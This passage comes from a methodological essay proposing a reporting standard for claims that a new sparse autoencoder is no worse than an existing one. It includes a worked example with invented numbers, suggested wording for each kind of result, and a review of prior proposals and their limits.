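| 9. Raw results | The score of every run on every test item | Leaving readers unable to check the analysis |

Item 5 is one interval around the difference because separate intervals around the scores can mislead, as Krishnamachari warns. Suppose two methods score 79 and 76, each with a standard error of 1. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, so a reader might conclude that the methods don't differ. But if the scores are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 5.8, which excludes zero.

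Item 6 includes dropped runs because failures can be one of a method's drawbacks. Suppose 27 of 30 training runs of a new SAE average 78.4 and the other three collapse and score 50. Leaving out those three would raise the reported average from 75.6 to 78.4. Krishnamachari advises writing the rule for excluding runs before the experiment, reporting how many runs the rule removed, and never excluding a run because of its score.

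### The standard filled in

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a group has found a way to train SAEs on GPT-2 small with less compute. The intended users explore a model by looking for single latents that match a concept, so the primary metric is the score of a one-latent probe, from 0 to 100. In a pilot, the standard deviation of scores between training runs was 2 points. With a margin of 2 points and a true drop in score of up to 0.5 points, the sample-size formula gives 28 training runs of each method, and the group does 30.

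| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Gain | Training one SAE takes 0.8 GPU-hours instead of 2.0, or 60% less. Using it costs the same. |
| 2. Comparator | The best existing SAE on this metric, which scores 79.0. The group tried 12 settings of each method. |
| 3. Controls | An SAE with a frozen random decoder scores 9.8 points below the comparator (8.8 to 10.8). A comparator stopped early in training scores 4.5 points below it (3.5 to 5.5). |
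| 4. Margin | 2 points. In the pilot, the comparator led the frozen SAE by at least 8 points (the lower end of the interval), and users should keep three-quarters of that. Set on 3 March; final test began on 20 April. |
| 5. Interval | The new SAE scores 78.4, a loss of 0.6 (−0.4 to 1.6). |
| 6. Runs | 30 training runs of each method at one layer, none dropped, all scored on the same 75 datasets. |
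| 7. Search | 12 settings of the new SAE, compared on 38 other datasets. Two secondary metrics: causal editing, a loss of 2.4 (1.2 to 3.6) with a floor of 4, and reconstruction, a loss of 0.3 (−0.2 to 0.8) with a floor of 3. |
| 8. Original | The new SAE scores 1.1 points above the original design (0.1 to 2.1). |
| 9. Raw results | Scores of every SAE on every dataset, with code and seeds. |

Both controls are worse than the comparator by more than the margin, so the benchmark can support a claim of parity. The new SAE passes on the primary metric and stays within both floors. The abstract may therefore contain this sentence:

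"Our SAEs take 60% less compute to train than standard SAEs. On one-latent probing, tested on 75 datasets at one layer of GPT-2 small, they are no worse than standard SAEs within the 2-point margin we set in advance. They scored 0.6 points lower (95% interval −0.4 to 1.6 points lower, 30 training runs of each). However, they lose 1.2 to 3.6 points on causal editing."

The sentence names the model, the layer and the number of datasets because the group tested no others. It also includes the loss on causal editing. That loss is within the floor, but its interval excludes zero, and people who want to steer models need to know about it.

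### Wording for each result

The table shows how to word other results the same study could have had, given a margin of 2 points. Positive numbers mean the new SAE is worse.

| Result | Example interval for the loss | What the abstract may say |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | −3 to −1 | "scores 1 to 3 points higher than the standard SAE" |
| Non-inferior within 2 points | −2.5 to 0.5 | "is no worse than the standard SAE, within a margin of 2 points" |
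| Equivalent within 2 points | −1 to 1 | "differs from the standard SAE by less than 2 points in either direction" |
| Non-inferior but worse | 0.5 to 1.5 | "scores 0.5 to 1.5 points lower, within our margin of 2" |
| Inconclusive | −1 to 4 | "may be as good as the standard SAE or up to 4 points worse" |
| Worse | 1 to 4 | "scores 1 to 4 points lower, and the loss may exceed our margin of 2" |

An interval from −1 to 1 also shows non-inferiority, so the group should use the wording for the claim it planned to test. "On par", "comparable" and "matches" could describe any of the last five rows, so a report that uses these terms should also give the margin and the interval.

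If the benchmark fails the check with the two controls, the group cannot call the new SAE "non-inferior" or "equivalent", however narrow the interval. The group could instead write that "this benchmark cannot show whether the new SAE is worse".

### Three existing proposals

An appendix to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has a four-point protocol for new SAE designs:

1. Train the three frozen baselines alongside the new SAE, on the same data and with the same settings.
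2. Score all four on every metric that the paper uses to argue that the SAE has learned meaningful features.
3. Use several seeds "where feasible".
4. Look at the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single verdict.

This is the most specific guidance on item 3, and its last point prevents a good average from hiding a loss. But the protocol tests whether a new SAE beats a null baseline, not whether it is as good as an existing SAE. It also doesn't specify how large a gap should count. Using the same settings for every SAE can be unfair to a baseline that needs different ones.

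Krishnamachari's guide for engineering and computer science papers covers more of the standard. His ten-point minimum includes strong baselines, a defined unit of analysis, independent runs, 95% intervals and enough information to reproduce the result. It also includes showing where the method does not help, which would be a good addition to item 7. For claims of parity, he asks for a margin declared in advance. In his model sentence, a lightweight job scheduler matches a heavier one to within 2% on delay (interval −1.1% to 1.4%) and uses 40% less compute (interval 36% to 44%).

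That sentence is better than most published claims, but it has no null baseline. If assigning jobs at random were only 1.5% slower than the heavy scheduler, a 2% margin would be too wide. Krishnamachari also allows authors to base the margin on a known noise floor, so less precise measurement can justify a wider margin.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, deals with the wording of claims that a method is "state of the art". Oh took up to 20 of the top models on each of ten public leaderboards and compared every pair. For the model with the better average, Oh checked three things:

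- whether its average lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the lead across tasks
- whether it won on more than 60% of tasks
- whether its lead would survive the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

About 52% of the 1,702 pairs failed at least one check, ranging from 39% on a language-model benchmark to 75% on a forecasting one. Oh concludes that authors should use phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and add win rates and effect sizes.

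These checks are for claims of superiority, so two equally good methods ought to fail them, but failing them is not evidence that the methods are equally good. On a speech-recognition leaderboard with eight datasets, only 9% of the pairs differed significantly, but eight datasets are too few to conclude that the rest were equivalent. The third check is easy to adapt to non-inferiority. Researchers can leave out each dataset in turn and see whether the interval still ends below the margin. If leaving out one dataset changes the conclusion, the paper should name that dataset.

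None of the three proposals addresses losses that build up over a series of papers, so item 8 has to come from the medical literature on biocreep.

### What each group can enforce

Only the authors know some of what a report should contain, especially when they set the margin and which variants they tried. They can record both in a public, time-stamped plan before the final test. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that an international committee of journal editors has required clinical trials to be registered as a condition of publication since 2005, partly to limit selective reporting of outcomes. Machine-learning conferences could ask for the same from authors who claim parity.

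Reviewers can check most of the other items without asking for new experiments. They can compare the margin with the comparator's lead over the null baseline and check whether the claim's wording matches the interval. Oh similarly suggests that reviewers ask whether a claim's language reflects the reported statistics. Oh also discourages routine requests for more baselines, because such requests push authors to compete for fragile leaderboard positions. A null baseline is a reasonable exception, since a claim of parity can't be judged without one. Reviewers also need to accept papers with inconclusive comparisons, or authors will have a reason to widen their margins.

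Krishnamachari has released a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to audit a draft against his advice. The tool could find missing items before submission, but a person should check its output. In Singh's audit, which also used language models, one supposed quotation was not in the source.

Benchmark maintainers can do the most, because their work serves every later paper. They could:

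- publish null baselines and degraded methods for each model and layer
- keep the original method's code working and rerun it when the benchmark changes
- show intervals next to scores, as Oh notes that Chatbot Arena already does
- keep some datasets private and score a new method on them only after its developers have submitted a margin.

Testing on datasets that only the maintainers hold would be the strongest safeguard, because researchers can't have seen results on those datasets beforehand. With a public plan alone, they could have run the experiment before publishing the plan.

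### Would the rules discourage exploration?

This standard needn't apply to exploratory work, which often starts with a few runs and no clear margin, and which could be hard to publish under rules written for confirmatory tests. Under CONSORT (2025), investigators should state the framework of their trial, which can be "exploratory" as well as superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. An exploratory interpretability paper could likewise report, "In five training runs of each, the new SAE averaged 75 and the standard one 79. We did not test for non-inferiority." The paper would only have to avoid describing the new SAE as "on par" with the standard one.

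That loss could still hurt them if reviewers prefer bolder papers. Oh makes this point about authors who hedge, and argues that individual authors can't change the norm. Conferences would have to tell reviewers that a paper labelled exploratory is not a failed confirmatory one.

### Would they favour rich laboratories?

Training runs are expensive, so a group with little compute will more often have to report an inconclusive result. The standard therefore favours rich laboratories when a report makes broad claims about training methods. But most of its items add little expense, because stating a margin, listing the variants, calculating an interval and releasing scores need no extra training.

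The compute needed for the rest depends heavily on the model. In the invented study, 30 runs each of the new SAE, the comparator, the frozen SAE and the original design take about 204 GPU-hours. The same compute would train only 17 of the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which took about 12 GPU-hours each. Following that paper's protocol with three seeds would take about 144 GPU-hours per layer, four times as much as training the new SAE alone.

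Groups that can't do all of this can narrow their claims. If maintainers released many training runs of the comparator and the baselines, a small group would need to train only its own method. Rich laboratories also have an advantage when there is no standard, because they can try more variants and publish the best. Item 7 lets readers see when this has happened.

### Would authors fill them in without thought?

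This is the most serious objection, because the problem has already occurred. Half of the margins in non-inferiority trials still have no stated reason, many years after CONSORT began recommending one. In machine learning, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* answers "Yes" to a conference checklist question about error bars, with the explanation that the appendix gives means and standard deviations for all metrics. But the autointerp scores came from a single run, so they have no standard deviation between runs.

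A form is more useful if it requires numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. An entry for the number of training runs behind each metric would have shown that autointerp was measured on only one. A careless author can still enter a poor margin, but readers can compare it with the null baseline's score on the line above. The bisoprolol trial's investigators drew the wrong conclusion, but they had reported the margin and the interval, so reviewers could find the error without the raw data.
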